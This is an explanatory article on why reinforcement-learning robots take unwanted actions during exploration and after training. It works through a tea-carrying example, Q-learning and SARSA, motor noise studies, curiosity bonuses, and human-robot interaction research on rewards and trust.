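# Unwanted actions during exploration in reinforcement learning, and why standard learning does not guarantee the decisions people want

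## What does a robot do when it learns by reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number set by a rule that people usually write in advance. Engineers use the method to train walking robots, programs that play board games, and language models. A robot that learns this way will sometimes try actions that nobody around it expected or wanted. When it has finished learning, it does whatever earns the most reward, which may differ from what its user would have chosen.

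Both weaknesses come from the kind of information the robot gets. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) compares the method with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer for each example. After each action, a reinforcement learner receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation, but nobody tells it which action would have been best in the long run. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), explains that a reward shows how good the chosen action was but not whether another would have been better, so the agent has to try other actions to find out.

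### A robot that carries tea

Suppose a home robot carries tea from the kitchen to a user who is watching television. Route A passes between the user and the television and takes 10 seconds. Route B goes behind the sofa and takes 12 seconds. The robot earns 20 points for delivering the tea and loses 1 point for every second on the way. The user dislikes route A because the robot blocks the screen, but the reward does not account for this. A reward that scores completion of the task and leaves out the user's other wishes is called a task reward.

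Even a careful person could make this omission, perhaps because they never imagined that the robot would fit through the gap. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study how people's beliefs about a robot shape the rewards they write. They point out that people may leave out situations they wrongly think impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

In this example, the *state* is the robot's situation: where it stands and whether it still holds the cup. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as setting off along route A. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance ("in the kitchen, take route A nine times in ten"). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent overview of the field, notes that treating the robot's observation as the complete state is a simplification. A real robot has only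 its sensors to go by, but the simplification does no harm here.

What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the task, often with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, which is safe when every task ends, as a tea delivery does. With γ = 1, route A returns 20 − 10 = 10 and route B returns 20 − 12 = 8. Discounting would not help the user either, because A stays ahead for any γ above zero, since it loses less reward along the way and delivers the tea sooner.

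The last term is the *action value*, written Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. If the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, the value of A in the kitchen is 10 and the value of B is 8. The robot starts without knowing these two numbers, and they are all it needs to learn.

### How the estimates improve

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple and much-used way to learn action values. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step it corrects a single entry:

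Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took there.
- r is the reward it received.
- s′ is the state it reached.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for any action a′ available in s′. If the task has ended, this is zero.
- γ is the discount rate.
- α (alpha), the step size, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the entry moves.

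The error in square brackets is the difference between the agent's old estimate of the action's value and a slightly better-informed one. The new estimate adds the reward the agent received to its best estimate of the rewards still to come. The agent then moves the old estimate some distance towards the new one.

Suppose the robot has already learned that the midpoint of route A, right in front of the television, is worth 15, because from there it loses 5 points over the remaining five seconds and then earns 20. Its estimate for setting out along A from the kitchen is still 4. It makes the first half of the trip in one step and loses 5 points. The new figure is −5 + 15 = 10, so the error is 6, and with α = 0.5 the estimate rises from 4 to 7. The next two trips raise it to 8.5 and then 9.25.

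Because of the max, the rule calculates each correction as if the robot will act as well as it can from s′ onward, whatever it really does next. The robot can therefore learn correct values for the best policy even while it acts badly. The only quantities in the update are rewards, earlier estimates and constants that the engineers set, so the table will be the same even if the user sighs each time the robot crosses in front of the screen.

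### Why the robot has to try the other route

Choosing the action with the highest estimate is called greedy, and a robot that always does this can get stuck.

Both estimates start at zero. On its first trip the robot happens to take route A, and the dog is asleep in the gap. The delivery takes 26 seconds and returns −6. With α = 0.5, and each whole trip treated as one step, the estimate for A falls to −3. Route B, still at zero, now has the higher estimate, so the robot takes it, receives 8, and raises the estimate for B to 4. From then on the robot keeps taking B, and its estimate climbs towards 8. The estimate for A stays at −3, even if the dog never lies in the gap again, because the robot only corrects estimates for actions it takes.

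Sutton and Barto measured how often a learner fails to find the best action. They generated 2,000 artificial problems, each with ten actions whose rewards varied at random around a fixed average, and let several learners make 1,000 choices on each. The purely greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best action had given low rewards, and it never tried that action again. It earned about 1 point per choice, where the best possible was about 1.55. Learners that occasionally picked an action at random did better in the long run. Sutton and Barto also say that the gap depends on the task. If rewards never varied, the greedy learner could identify the best action by trying each one once. But homes change, and a route that was slow last month may be quick today because somebody moved the sofa.

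"Best" and "poor" here describe how much reward the robot earns. The robot stuck on route B fails by that standard because it loses 2 points on every trip, but its user is perfectly happy with it.

### Three ways of exploring

*Exploration* means taking actions other than the one currently rated best in order to learn their value. The simplest rule for exploring is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) choice. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. The random pick can be the top-rated action, so with two routes and ε = 0.1, the robot takes the lower-rated route on 5% of trips. In Sutton and Barto's ten-action problems, a learner with ε = 0.1 could never choose the best action more than 91% of the time, however much it had learned. With ε = 0.01, it learned more slowly but would eventually do better. Engineers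 often start with a large ε and shrink it as the agent learns.

ε-greedy choice ignores how bad the alternatives look. If the robot had a third route on which it always got stuck under the table, a random pick would be as likely to send it there as along route B. The second method, Boltzmann or softmax exploration, weights the choice by estimated value. In the form that *The many faces of optimism* (2008) gives, the probability of action a in state s is

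exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and T, the "temperature", sets how much the agent explores. With estimates of 10 and 8 and T = 1, the robot takes A on about 88% of trips and B on 12%. At T = 10 the split is 55 to 45, close to a coin toss. As T falls towards zero the choice becomes greedy. A route with an estimate of −30 would, at T = 1, practically never come up again.

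*MaxInfoRL* (2024), which proposes a more purposeful way to explore, repeats an earlier criticism that the weighting in Boltzmann exploration ignores how uncertain the estimates are. An estimate of 8 based on one trip gets the same probability as an estimate of 8 based on a thousand. The robot also has to get stuck under the table before it gives that route a low estimate.

Both methods suit problems with only a few possible actions. A robot's motors take commands from a continuous range, so a table cannot list every possible wheel speed. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual solution for policies that give one definite command for each state, which is to add random noise to the command. The noise is often Gaussian, meaning it is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the policy calls for 0.5 metres per second and the noise has a standard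 deviation of 0.1, about two commands in three fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and roughly one in twenty falls outside 0.3 to 0.7. Some of these deviations will earn more reward, and learning shifts the policy towards those. The deviations look like twitching to a person watching, and they can wear out or damage the robot.

None of these rules has any place for the user's opinion of the action it is about to produce.

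### What the guarantee promises

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that, given enough exploration, Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the true values of the best policy. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards and a separate table entry for each state-action pair, provided that two further conditions hold.

One condition is that, for each pair of state and action, the step sizes over all its updates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to, however wrong it was at the start. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for chance variation, such as the sleeping dog, to average out. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. With a constant α of 0.5, the squares add up to infinity, and the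 estimate for route A would keep jumping whenever a trip went unusually well or badly.

The other condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this requirement may seem strong, but say that under the random conditions of their theorem, neither Q-learning nor any other method could be guaranteed to find the best policy with a weaker one.

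The basic theorem requires γ below 1, but the tea robot counts all rewards equally, so its γ is 1. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) proves the same result differently, and its proof covers γ = 1 if every policy leads to a final state where rewards and penalties stop. The tea robot meets this condition as long as both routes end at the user's side and it cannot circle the sofa for ever.

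Kaelbling and colleagues call such guarantees of eventual success "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since a learner that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum may be more useful than one that slowly reaches all of it. *The many faces of optimism* adds that with ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. The theorem is still the right place to start, because it describes the method at its best. For the tea robot, it requires that the robot keep trying route A throughout its training, and it guarantees that the robot will end up rating A above B.

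### Two failures, and two meanings of surprise

An *unwanted action* is one the user would have rejected if asked beforehand, whether or not it lowers the reward. The tea robot can take such actions for two different reasons.

Early on, the robot's estimates may favour route B. One evening the random part of its policy selects route A, and the robot rolls in front of the television during the last minute of a match. This exploration helps it learn the value of A. Months later, the estimates have settled and the engineers have set ε to zero, so the robot no longer explores. It now crosses in front of the screen every evening because A is the right decision according to the reward it was given.

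Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. If the engineers switch exploration off, the random crossings stop, but a robot that has already learned to favour A keeps taking it. If they leave exploration on and subtract 3 points for blocking the television, A is worth 7 and B is worth 8, so the trained robot will go round the sofa. It will still cross in front of the screen several times before it learns not to.

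Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, ran into both problems with a robot that learned to navigate a grid. They warn that standard learning does not guarantee decisions people find desirable. For example, exploration may lead to outcomes that conflict with what users expect. Their correcting mechanism replaces some of the robot's actions with ones the user prefers. They left it running after exploration had ended because nothing guaranteed that the final policy would include the preferred actions.

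The phrase "user expectations" is ambiguous, because *expect* can mean predict or require. Angelopoulos and colleagues asked participants how far the robot had behaved as expected, and collected their preferences about its route separately. For Mechergui and Sreedharan, a user's expectations are requirements about which states the robot should reach and which it should avoid, which is much closer to what the user wants. It is better to keep *expect* for prediction. A user who has only seen the robot cross in front of the television for a month can predict the next crossing and dislike it as much as the first, and will be surprised but pleased if the robot goes round the back instead.

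## How does random exploration produce actions the user did not expect?

Once the engineers penalize the tea robot for blocking the television, it learns to rate route B higher, at 8 versus 7 for route A. With ε = 0.1, it still takes route A on 5% of trips. At ten trips a day, it crosses in front of the screen about once every two days.

With k actions, ε-greedy picks each action other than the best-rated one with probability ε/k, however bad its estimate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, points out that this kind of exploration does nothing to avoid dangerous situations. *Don't do it* (2022), which proposes a version of ε-greedy with safety rules, warns that an unchecked random pick could harm the robot or others.

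The chance of a lower-rated move depends on the number of decisions as well as on ε. So far a whole trip has counted as one decision. If the robot chose between two moves at each of 20 points on the trip, it would make at least one lower-rated move on 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of trips. It could correct most of these moves at the next step, but at the top of a staircase it might fall before it could do so.

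### Walking along a cliff

A small problem in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how much reward such slips can lose. An agent walks across a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest path goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, so its return is −13.

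Sutton and Barto compared two learners on this grid, both with ε = 0.1. One was Q-learning. The other was SARSA, whose update differs in a single term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent really takes next, even if it picks that action at random. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in s′ instead. (The name SARSA lists the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.)

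Consider a cell on the edge of the cliff, six steps from the goal. If the agent made no further mistakes after its next move, the four moves would be worth:

- right: −6
- up: −8, because the agent wastes two steps
- left: −8, for the same reason
- down: −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for walking the whole path again

Q-learning takes the highest of these, so it values the cell at −6. But an ε-greedy agent moves right with probability 0.925 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.025. The average over what it really does next is

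0.925 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−8 − 8 − 113) ≈ −8.8

SARSA's corrections average out to a figure like this one, but its estimates are even lower because the agent can also slip at every later cell along the edge. A detour one row higher adds only two steps, so SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, while Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

The edge path is the best one for an agent that never slips, but during training the agent slips regularly. How often it falls depends on how many of its decisions it makes next to the cliff. In the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a software version of the same problem, the cliff fills every cell of the bottom row between the start and the goal. The shortest path involves 13 decisions, and 11 of them carry a risk: one in the start cell, which has the cliff immediately to its right, and ten in the cells directly above the cliff.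 The other two, above the start and above the goal, are safe. At each risky decision the chance of stepping over the edge is ε/4 = 0.025, so the chance of at least one fall in an episode is

1 − 0.975^11 ≈ 24%

This is an approximation, because a random step up or back changes the number of risky cells the agent passes through. After a fall, the agent starts again with the same odds of falling, so it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average. It loses 32 points to these falls, more than twice what it loses by walking. A path along the top row takes 17 steps, but only its start cell is next to the cliff. On this path, the agent loses 4 more points by walking and about 30 fewer to falls.

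This is why Q-learning found the shorter path and still scored worse than SARSA during training. Q-learning's path is better if the engineers can train in a simulator and then switch exploration off, but SARSA has the advantage if the robot learns in somebody's home, where the falls during training are real.

SARSA avoids only the dangers that the reward penalizes. It keeps away from the cliff because a fall subtracts 100 points. If a vase stood beside the robot's path and the reward did not penalize breaking it, SARSA would pass the vase as closely as Q-learning would. Either learner also has to fall at least once before its table reflects the penalty.

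### Random noise in a real motor

A robot arm or leg makes many decisions every second, and the random noise that engineers add to its motor commands disturbs every one of them. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, examined what this does to the machine. The standard method is

aₜ = μ(sₜ) + zₜ

where μ(sₜ) is the command that the policy gives in state sₜ, and zₜ is noise that the learner draws afresh at every step from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Because each draw is independent of the last, the noise can push a joint forwards at one moment and backwards at the next. This shakes the robot and wears out its motors. It also explores poorly, because a heavy arm cannot follow such fast changes and successive pushes cancel out.

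One alternative is to disturb the policy itself. The learner draws the noise once, at the start of an episode, and adds it to the policy's internal parameters θ:

aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ + z)

This gives more consistent behaviour, but it becomes hard to manage when the policy has many parameters. Raffin and colleagues built on a compromise called state-dependent exploration:

aₜ = μ(sₜ) + z(sₜ; w)

Here the noise is a function of the state, and the learner draws the function's parameters w at random. Until it draws new ones, the same state gets the same noise, so the noise changes smoothly as the robot moves. In the original method, w stays fixed for a whole episode. Raffin and colleagues redraw it every n steps, which lets engineers choose how smooth the exploration is. They also compute the noise from features the policy has learned instead of the raw state.

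They measured the shaking with a *continuity cost*:

C = 100 × average of [ (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) / Δmax ]²

where Δmax is the largest change a command can make. A constant command scores 0, and one that jumps from limit to limit at every step scores 100. For example, if the tea robot's speed can range from 0 to 1 metre per second and its policy asks for a steady 0.5, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a cost of about 2.

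Raffin and colleagues first trained four simulated walking machines with Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm popular in robotics. Each result below gives the return, then the continuity cost during training, both averaged over ten runs of a million steps.

| Exploration | Half-cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
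| Independent noise | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| Noise in the policy's parameters | 2,834 / 2.9 | 3,294 / 2.1 | 1,685 / 2.2 | 2,294 / 1.8 |
| State-dependent, redrawn every 8 steps | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
| State-dependent, redrawn every 64 steps | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |
| State-dependent, redrawn once per episode | 2,741 / 3.1 | 3,044 / 2.6 | 2,503 / 1.8 | 2,267 / 2.2 |

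Redrawing every 8 steps gave a lower continuity cost than independent noise on all four machines. It also gave a higher return on three of them, though the difference on the ant is small enough to be due to chance. Independent noise still looks like a reasonable choice in a simulator, because it earned good returns and there is no motor for the shaking to wear out.

The result was different on the real robot, the neck of a humanoid, which is a flexible column that four tendons pull into position. The learner adjusted the tendon forces 30 times a second. For safety, Raffin and colleagues limited each adjustment to 5 newtons and kept the forces between 10 and 40 newtons. They tried independent noise first and had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, which friction against the bearings would have broken. The force limits did not prevent this because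 each command was within them, and the damage came from how rapidly the commands alternated.

Raffin and colleagues then spent two hours training each of two policies, one with state-dependent exploration and the other with independent noise filtered to remove fast changes. Both policies brought the neck to within 3 millimetres of its target on average, but the one trained with filtered noise moved with nearly twice as much jitter (0.38 degrees against 0.20). They also used state-dependent exploration to train a four-legged robot to walk and a model car to drive, entirely on the real machines.

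### Smoother noise reaches further

State-dependent exploration and coloured noise are two ways to link each push to the last. The power of coloured noise at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so slow changes dominate more as β increases. White noise, which is independent from one step to the next, has β = 0. Pink noise has β = 1 and red noise has β = 2.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, compared state-dependent exploration with 49 schedules that start training with one of seven noise colours and end with the same colour or another. They ran each of the 50 methods 30 times on each of four simulated tasks, three with a robot arm and one with a robot hand, for a total of 6,000 training runs. They measured jerkiness as the average of (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)², which is zero when a command changes by the same amount at every step.

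Red noise cut this jerk to 32% of the white-noise level, state-dependent exploration to 44%, and pink noise to 53%. State-dependent exploration also learned the least efficiently of all fifty methods. That result may understate how well it can learn, because López and Cruz redrew its noise only once per episode, and Raffin and colleagues had mostly got better returns by redrawing it more often.

The effect on learning was weaker. No method reached a significantly higher final success rate than white noise. The arm learned faster on average with most of the coloured schedules, but much of that gain came from the easiest task, in which the arm only has to reach a point. On the task of picking up and placing a block, 15 of the 48 coloured schedules led to significantly slower learning than white noise. López and Cruz suggest that strongly linked noise can hold the gripper open or shut for so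 long that the arm rarely discovers how to grasp. The colour at the end of training made no difference to learning, but ending with red cut the jerk by 40 to 50%. López and Cruz recommend red noise for robot learning, but have not yet confirmed the benefit on a physical robot.

Another measurement from the same study matters more to a person near the arm. When noise alone drove the arm for 50 steps at a time, the gripper strayed an average of 24.5 centimetres from its starting point with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red, even though red noise had a nineteenth of the jerk. White noise moves the gripper less because its pushes are independent and mostly cancel. After 50 independent pushes, the total is typically about √50, or 7, times the size of one push. If the same push lasted for all 50 steps, the total would be 50 times its size, and red noise lies between these extremes.

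Smooth exploration therefore protects the motors without making the robot's actions more predictable. An arm with white noise trembles around its learned path, so a person beside it could reasonably guess where it will be in two seconds. With red noise, the arm may glide 60 centimetres towards the person's cup in a movement that looks deliberate, though they can see no reason for it.

### Exploring on purpose

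Random exploration wastes steps on actions whose value the agent already knows. Directing the agent towards actions it is unsure about can speed up learning a great deal, but it also gives the agent a reason to take actions it has rarely tried, including some the user would reject.

A standard rule of this kind picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound:

Q(a) + c √( ln t / N(a) )

where t is the number of the current trip, N(a) is how often the agent has taken action a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose the ε-greedy tea robot has made 95 trips by route B and 5 by route A, with estimates of 8 and 7, and the engineers now switch it to this rule with c = 2. On trip 101, B scores 8 + 0.44 = 8.44 and A scores 7 + 1.92 = 8.92. The robot takes A. It takes A on the next three trips too, until the bonus has shrunk enough for B to win again. The user sees four crossings in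 a row, and they happen precisely because crossings had been rare.

Optimistic exploration works similarly. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it has not tried is excellent until it learns otherwise from experience. The well-known R-MAX algorithm makes this assumption explicitly. In a grid-world experiment in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an explorer adapted from R-MAX made an unsafe move on its third action and got stuck. On another map, the exploration bonuses were much higher in the direction that the most cautious explorer avoided.

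Optimism can also enter by accident. Every reward on the cliff grid is negative, so a table that starts at zero overestimates the value of every move. Once the agent has tried the other moves in a cell, their estimates fall below zero, and the untried step into the cliff has the highest estimate. The agent then walks off the cliff even with ε set to zero. Before Q-learning can settle on the edge path, the agent has to fall at least once from each of the 11 risky cells, because in a plain table a fall from one cell doesn't change the estimates for stepping off from the others.

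*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that following one exploration plan over a long period could do more harm than taking random actions. A random deviation usually lasts only one step, but an agent that plans to investigate the balcony will keep going until it gets there.

A third approach rewards the agent for novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave agents a curiosity bonus in several Atari games. One neural network, with fixed random weights, turns each screen into a set of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reaching the first reward takes a long series of correct moves, the same learning algorithm averaged 8,152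 points with the bonus and 2,497 without it.

Burda and colleagues also noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and climbed on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that the agent kept earning a bonus for these situations because they are hard to reach and so stayed rare in its experience. Dying also carried little penalty, because they let the curiosity return continue past "game over". They did this so that the risk of losing a life would not make the agent too cautious, which is sensible in a game that can be restarted without harm.

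Other curiosity bonuses reward the agent for failing to predict what it will see next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is unpredictable and the bonus never runs out. When Burda and colleagues tested this kind of bonus, the agent went back and forth between two rooms because random delays in the controls kept it from predicting which room it would end up in. Their own bonus avoids the problem because its prediction task has no randomness. In a home, pets and people are much harder to predict than furniture. A robot with the older kind of bonus might keep startling the dog because the dog reacts differently each time.

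Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment whose rules a computer could calculate. Such an agent can never safely conclude that an untried course of action is worthless, so it has to keep trying everything. If an action has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance that 500 attempts destroy it is 99.3%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the agent cannot find a way to get almost the maximum reward for ever, then for any event, it will either cause the event or eventually lose every real chance of causing it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

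The theorem sets no time limit, and household robots don't have to meet such a demanding standard. Still, it shows that a guarantee of optimality may not rule out permanent damage, because the standard compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present position. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs meets the standard, since nothing it could do would earn more reward. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

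### Lowering ε over time

The usual way to limit unwanted random actions is to reduce ε as the robot learns. Suppose the tea robot rates B best from the start and uses ε = 1/t on trip t. The expected number of random picks is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the robot still tries both routes infinitely often, as the convergence theorem requires. But the sum grows slowly, reaching only about 8.8 over the 3,650 trips of the first year. On average, half of those picks fall on route A, so the user sees between four and five crossings that year, compared with about 180 under a constant ε of 0.1.

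This is a large improvement, and it may be enough for a simple task in a stable home. But about half of the year's crossings come in the first five days, when the user knows the robot least, and the later ones are so rare that nobody is ready for them. In the second year, the robot crosses at a rate of about once in three years, so a user who relies on route B will probably think the robot has broken down.

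A low ε also makes the robot slow to notice change. If the family moves the television to another wall after a year, and route A no longer blocks it, A becomes the better route. But the robot has a 71% chance of not trying A at all in the second year. The engineers can raise ε again, but that brings the random actions back.

On the cliff grid, lowering ε reduces the risk of walking along the edge. At ε = 0.01, an agent on that path has a 2.7% chance of falling in each episode. Below about 0.0075, the expected penalty for falling is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps of the shortest detour, so SARSA, given enough time to adjust, also moves to the edge path. If the engineers then return ε to 0.1 so that the agent can adapt to a new layout, it starts this period of greater exploration on the edge path, with a 24% chance of falling in each episode.

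## What happens when a robot learns in front of people?

The tea robot's reward doesn't depend on its user's sighs. The humanoid robot in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2008) instead had a reward based on people's reactions. It adjusted how close it stood to a person, how much it met their gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. People differ in what they find comfortable. Two people in conversation usually settle such things without thinking, but the robot had to work them out from small signals in the other person's body.

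### A reward based on body language

The reward had two parts:

R = a × (share of the time the person looked at the robot) − b × (distance the person moved)

Here a and b are fixed weights. The robot got a high reward when a person stood still and watched it, and a low reward when the person backed off or looked away.

The robot learned by policy gradient reinforcement learning, which improves the policy directly instead of using a table of action values. The policy here is a short list of settings, such as a distance in centimetres. Before each update, the robot tried ten variations of its current settings on the person. In a simple version of the method, each variation randomly raises each setting a little, lowers it a little or leaves it unchanged. For each setting, the robot then compares the average reward of the trials with the higher value to that of the trials with the lower value,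 and moves the setting a step in the better direction. Because each trial varies all the settings at once, ten trials give some information about every setting.

Suppose the robot stands 100 centimetres from a person and tries moving to 85 and 115. It earns 1 point for each percent of the time the person looks at it and loses 1 point for every centimetre they move. A person who likes plenty of room looks at the robot 80% of the time at either distance, but steps back 30 centimetres when it stands at 85 and only 5 when it stands at 115. The robot earns 50 points at 85 and 75 at 115, so it moves further away.

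Fifteen people took part in a pilot study by Mitsunaga and colleagues. The researchers analysed the results for 12 of them and concluded that the robot could adapt to individual preferences on its own. They excluded the other three, who did not move or look away as the robot's behaviour became inappropriate but showed their discomfort in words and facial expressions. The reward did not include words or facial expressions, and the researchers aborted these runs.

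The exclusions limit what we can conclude from the result. The method worked with people whose discomfort showed in their feet and eyes, but it failed with three of the 15 participants. With such a small sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

Exploration and the reward contributed to the failure in different ways. Exploration exposed everyone, including the 12, to some awkward moments. The robot had to stand at 85 centimetres to find out that a person disliked that distance, and it ran ten more trials before every update. But if each variation stays close to the current settings, exploration alone only makes the robot's settings vary around where they started.

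The robot could end up at a much worse distance because of how the reward works. It earns about 80 points at any distance if the person stands still and keeps looking. One trial may score 81 and another 78 because the person glanced at a clock, and the robot will treat the difference as a preference. If every update moves it 15 centimetres in an effectively random direction, it will typically be about 47 centimetres from its starting distance after ten updates. The reward doesn't correct this drift, since a person who is uncomfortable but polite produces the same score as a contented one.

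If the reward had taken expressions into account, these three people would still have had a first uncomfortable trial, but the robot could have been kept from going further. Switching exploration off would have prevented the drift, but it would also have left all 15 people with the starting settings, whether they liked them or not.

Later work uses people's stated choices to interpret their body signals. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), participants worked with a robot on a chemical task and compared pairs of settings for its movements, including its speed, its distance from them and its height relative to their heads. A model then learned to predict their preferences from their behaviour and the robot's. Its predictions were accurate enough that a robot might eventually adjust its movements without asking. The researchers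 still plan to test the model on a robot that adapts as it works. The model would help people like the three excluded participants only if their discomfort showed in the behaviour it tracks.

### What onlookers think the robot is doing

People can send a robot useful signals only if they have some idea of what it is learning from. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how observers understand a learning agent when they can only watch it. They first showed nine people videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake, a grid with holes that resembles the cliff problem. They sorted the comments people made while watching into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

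Some observers recognised trial and error. One said the agent was just trying out different moves. Another thought it was following a system: one step down and one right, then two down and one right, and so on. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that observers may see more deliberate strategy than there is. They acknowledge that they encouraged human comparisons by using a humanlike figure and asking what was going on in the agent's "brain".

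In a second study, 34 people watched two service robots learn, one cleaning a room with vases and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. The agents now looked like machines, and the one pushing the box used a learning method suited to continuous movements. The same four themes appeared in the 816 responses.

In the first study, an observer wrongly inferred that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not encode safety. Somebody who believes this about a robot at home may leave a vase beside its route or let a toddler play nearby. The robot may have avoided the vase so far only because the shortest path lay elsewhere.

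A person may also make the opposite mistake of seeing a random movement as a decision, and conclude that the robot wants something from them or has decided to ignore them. If they then step aside to be helpful, a robot with the body-language reward counts their movement as a sign of discomfort.

### Trust in a robot that is still learning

Mistakes during learning might be expected to make people trust a robot less. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, set out a study to compare robots that learned in different ways. The robot's job was to prepare a plate for someone in care: it had to pick up a knife, cut a banana in half, choose the right medicine and pour it onto the plate. Each participant would watch a video of one of four kinds of training:

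- **Download:** the robot received the skill from the cloud, with no visible learning.
- **Reinforcement learning:** it improved by trial and error on its own.
- **Interactive reinforcement learning:** a person pressed a green or red button to approve or disapprove of its attempts.
- **Learning from demonstration:** a person showed it how to do parts of the task between attempts.

All four groups would then see the same video of the finished skill, followed by nine test attempts with an overall success rate of 80%. To make the tests feel risky, the researchers replaced the plastic knife with a large metal one and the vitamins with medicines labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics. Participants could press a red stop button if they felt unsafe or thought the robot was about to fail. The researchers planned to recruit 60 people and at least 12 professional caregivers to take part remotely,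 and another 60 people to take part in person.

Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues report in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior* (2023) that participants' trust in the robot was related to how successful they thought it was, not to how it had learned. The learning method did affect how humanlike the robot seemed, and it seemed less so when people were more involved in its learning. Care partners rated its success with the medicine lower than the general population did. People viewed the robot more favourably when it was physically present, although the researchers had predicted that they would trust it less in person.

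Watching trial and error did not by itself put people off, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to learn on site. But the participants saw the robot train on film, with a plastic knife, and were not in the room while it practised. The design also held the robot's real performance constant across the learning methods. Perceived success may therefore have increased trust, but people who already trusted the robot may also have judged the same attempts more kindly.

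People's opinion of a robot can differ from how well it performs. Senft, Baxter and colleagues at the University of Plymouth (2016) found in *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* that people tended to prefer a robot that learned, and rated its capabilities higher even when it performed worse. They suggest that a robot's learning can make a new task feel like less effort for the user. An engineer who relied on satisfaction ratings could miss that the robot was performing worse.

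Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026), in *Human or Agent*, also found that trust and performance were only partly related. They trained reinforcement learners with demonstrations from people of varying skill, or with no human data, and asked participants to rate the results. One experiment used the video game *Seaquest*, and the other used a physical robot that had to guide a loop along a wire.

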